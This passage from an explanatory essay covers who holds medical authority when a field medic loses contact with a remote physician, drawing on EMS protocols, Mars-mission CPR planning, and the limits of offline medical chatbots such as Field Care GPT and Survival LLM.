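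An order can also become outdated when the patient's condition changes. A physician who adds "if the dressing soaks through, go down to 90" has decided for both a bleeding and a stable casualty, and the medic can act in either case without another call. Moving the casualty may also change which order is right, for instance if a surgeon turns out to be twenty minutes away instead of six hours. The physician should state such conditions while giving the order, since the link may fail mid-conversation. When the link is intermittent, a short window is better used for these instructions than for a precise number that will soon be out of date.

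Orders to withhold treatment also need an end point. San Diego's crews give the treatments in their protocols unless a base hospital physician has told them to withhold one or another exception applies. The county's rule on communication failure does not specify when such an instruction lapses. This omission hardly matters on a short drive to hospital, but if a physician tells a medic to give no more fluid and the link then fails for six hours, an instruction that was right for the first half-hour could kill the casualty later.

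The medical director writes standing orders for times when no physician is on the line, so losing the link does not make them out of date. New Jersey requires its communication failure protocols to be reviewed every year.

### When contact returns

In San Diego and New Jersey, the crew must tell the hospital what it did as soon as contact returns, and the physician can direct what happens next. San Diego County EMS Office's *Protocol Standards* (2024) also allows crews to continue standing orders after making contact unless the base hospital directs otherwise. If the same rule applied in the truck, the medic could keep a target of 90 while reporting. The old target would not return automatically, and the physician would have to ask for a change.

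The pump should not restore the physician's target by itself. The physician may have sent another command while the link was down, without knowing that it had not arrived. If that command reaches the pump when the link returns ten minutes later, it will be based on the patient's earlier condition and perhaps on a fuller bag. The pump can protect against this by checking when the physician sent each command and rejecting any sent before the reconnection. The physician's screen should show these rejections.

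The medic's report should cover the current pressure, the fluid given and remaining, and every change to the target and the reason for it. It should also be quick, because at 64 mL a minute the medic would use 192 mL of fluid during a three-minute call, the average length on the Massachusetts physicians' line.

An intermittent link makes handover much harder, because a complete handover every few minutes would take up most of the medic's time. If the pump's target changed with each reconnection, the rate would also swing between 64 and 44 mL a minute for no medical reason. The simplest answer is to leave the medic in charge of the target until the medic and physician have spoken and the physician has explicitly taken back control. The physician would lose some influence when the connection was poor, but everyone would know who was in control.

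### Medical care on the way to Mars

In spaceflight, distance alone can delay a link. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, so a question and its answer can take more than 40 minutes. With the longest delay, the bag in the truck would be empty before the medic's question reached the physician. A physician on the ground can talk a crew in low orbit through a procedure, but a crew near Mars must make any decision that cannot wait for a reply, even with a perfect connection.

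*Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) during spaceflight* (Hinkelbein, Kerkhoff and colleagues, 2020) estimates, from the rate in the general population, that a crew of six would have about one medical emergency on a trip to Mars and back. The paper also cites a newer model that gives a much lower rate for illness serious enough to require evacuation from low orbit. Evacuation on the way to Mars would be difficult or impossible.

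For cardiac arrest, they recommend that the nearest crew member begin chest compressions at once, using a technique that needs no equipment. Advanced treatment follows when others arrive. They also match the treatment to the people likely to be present, so a crew member who has not trained to put a breathing tube into the windpipe should use a simpler device that sits above it. Because this choice is made in advance, an untrained rescuer does not need a specialist to talk them through the harder procedure.

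Hinkelbein and colleagues used experiments to help choose among the techniques, some on aircraft flights that briefly produce weightlessness and others in simulated weightlessness on the ground. These experiments tested how well people could compress a chest, not whether a crew made good decisions without a doctor. No crew has performed CPR on a person in space, so the recommendations are untested on real patients.

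Each crew has at least one medical officer with extra training, but that officer may be the one who falls ill. Any rule that gives authority to "the crew" therefore has to list who takes over next. The truck needs such a list too. If the medic is wounded and the phone is dead, control of the pump falls to a soldier who may never have seen one. A short list of permitted actions (stop, restart at the default, call the medic at the next position) would help him more than a full set of controls.

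### Software in the physician's place

Tran and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh have built Field Care GPT, a chatbot that draws on 29 military medical texts and runs on a powerful laptop without a network. They want it to let an average soldier find battlefield medical knowledge quickly, and the people they built it for asked for a "90% solution".

In a pilot test, six expert referees judged the program's answers to 14 questions about injuries such as burns, crush injuries and penetrating wounds. On average they found 95.2% of the answers acceptable, which would be 80 of 84 verdicts if every referee judged every answer. The objections concerned the wording of two answers and the order of the program's advice. An answer took 48 seconds on average.

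The result is encouraging but comes from Tran, a co-inventor of the program. Fourteen questions are also too few to reveal an error that occurs once in fifty answers. The developers have begun an evaluation with 200 questions. They also ran the program alongside first responders during a simulated evacuation in rural California and saw no inappropriate answers, though Tran does not say how many questions it was asked.

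A "90% solution", which is wrong one time in ten, is more useful to a medic, who may recognise the wrong answer, than to a rifleman, who cannot. Both also have to describe the casualty. If the user doesn't mention that a dressing is wet, the program can give advice that would suit a different injury. A physician on the phone can make the same mistake, but an experienced one is more likely to ask about the dressing.

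An offline assistant's accuracy also depends on the computer it runs on. Survival LLM, a civilian program, also works offline and answers first-aid questions. Tom's Guide's *I found a free AI chatbot that works without Wi-Fi* reports that its developer tested it on 22 emergency questions. The largest models got 21 right, and the one recommended for computers with 16 to 31 gigabytes of memory got 14. Hackaday's *An AI Chatbot For The Apocalypse* (2026) reports that a model that scored 21 needs at least 128 gigabytes. Because the installer selects a model to suit the computer, two soldiers could believe they had the same assistant when one soldier's was far worse. A medical director would therefore have to approve a particular model on a particular machine.

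Tran suggests that soldiers might one day reach a Field Care GPT server over a local radio network. That would let a small device use a better model, but the assistant would again depend on a radio link. A unit under radio silence would lose access to the assistant and the remote physician at the same time.

Such software does not gain the physician's authority by being available when the physician is not. It can only offer suggestions, like an app that a paramedic downloads privately. At the emergency level of the PACE plan, it resembles the manuals and textbooks that Robbins and colleagues tell units to pack, which can explain how to perform an operation but don't give a medic permission to do it. Under the Californian rules, a Yolo paramedic without radio contact could not give a drug that needs a physician's order, even if the software recommended it. A Monterey paramedic might be able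 to, but only because of the county's policy and the paramedic's own judgement.

A medical director could write a limited role for the software into the rules for lost contact. For example, a medic who has tried two ways of reaching a physician might be allowed to follow the program's dose for three named drugs. The authority would belong to the medic acting under the director, and the director would share responsibility for the choice of program. Survival LLM lets users add their own documents, and a military program with that feature could search the unit's standing orders. The director would then need to control the document library, because anyone who could replace a page might make it appear that the orders had changed.

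Vendors tend to promise that people will stay in charge. Gulf News' *LifeBot unveils medical command network at Abu Dhabi military medicine congress* describes a system that connects medics with physicians and includes decision-support software. The company says a clinician must start each task and approve the results before the system shares them. This safeguard cannot operate without a link if the clinician is the remote physician, and if the clinician is the medic, the person asking for a second opinion also approves it.

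The software may also contradict the physician's last order. Suppose the physician asked for a systolic pressure of 110 because of the head injury, the phone has failed, and the laptop recommends 90 because of the bleeding. The physician's order was at least given for this casualty, so the laptop's general advice should not automatically cancel it. If the laptop instead recommends 110, its recommendation should not renew an order that has lapsed. The medic can treat either recommendation as a reason to re-examine the casualty, and should report it to the physician when the phone works again.
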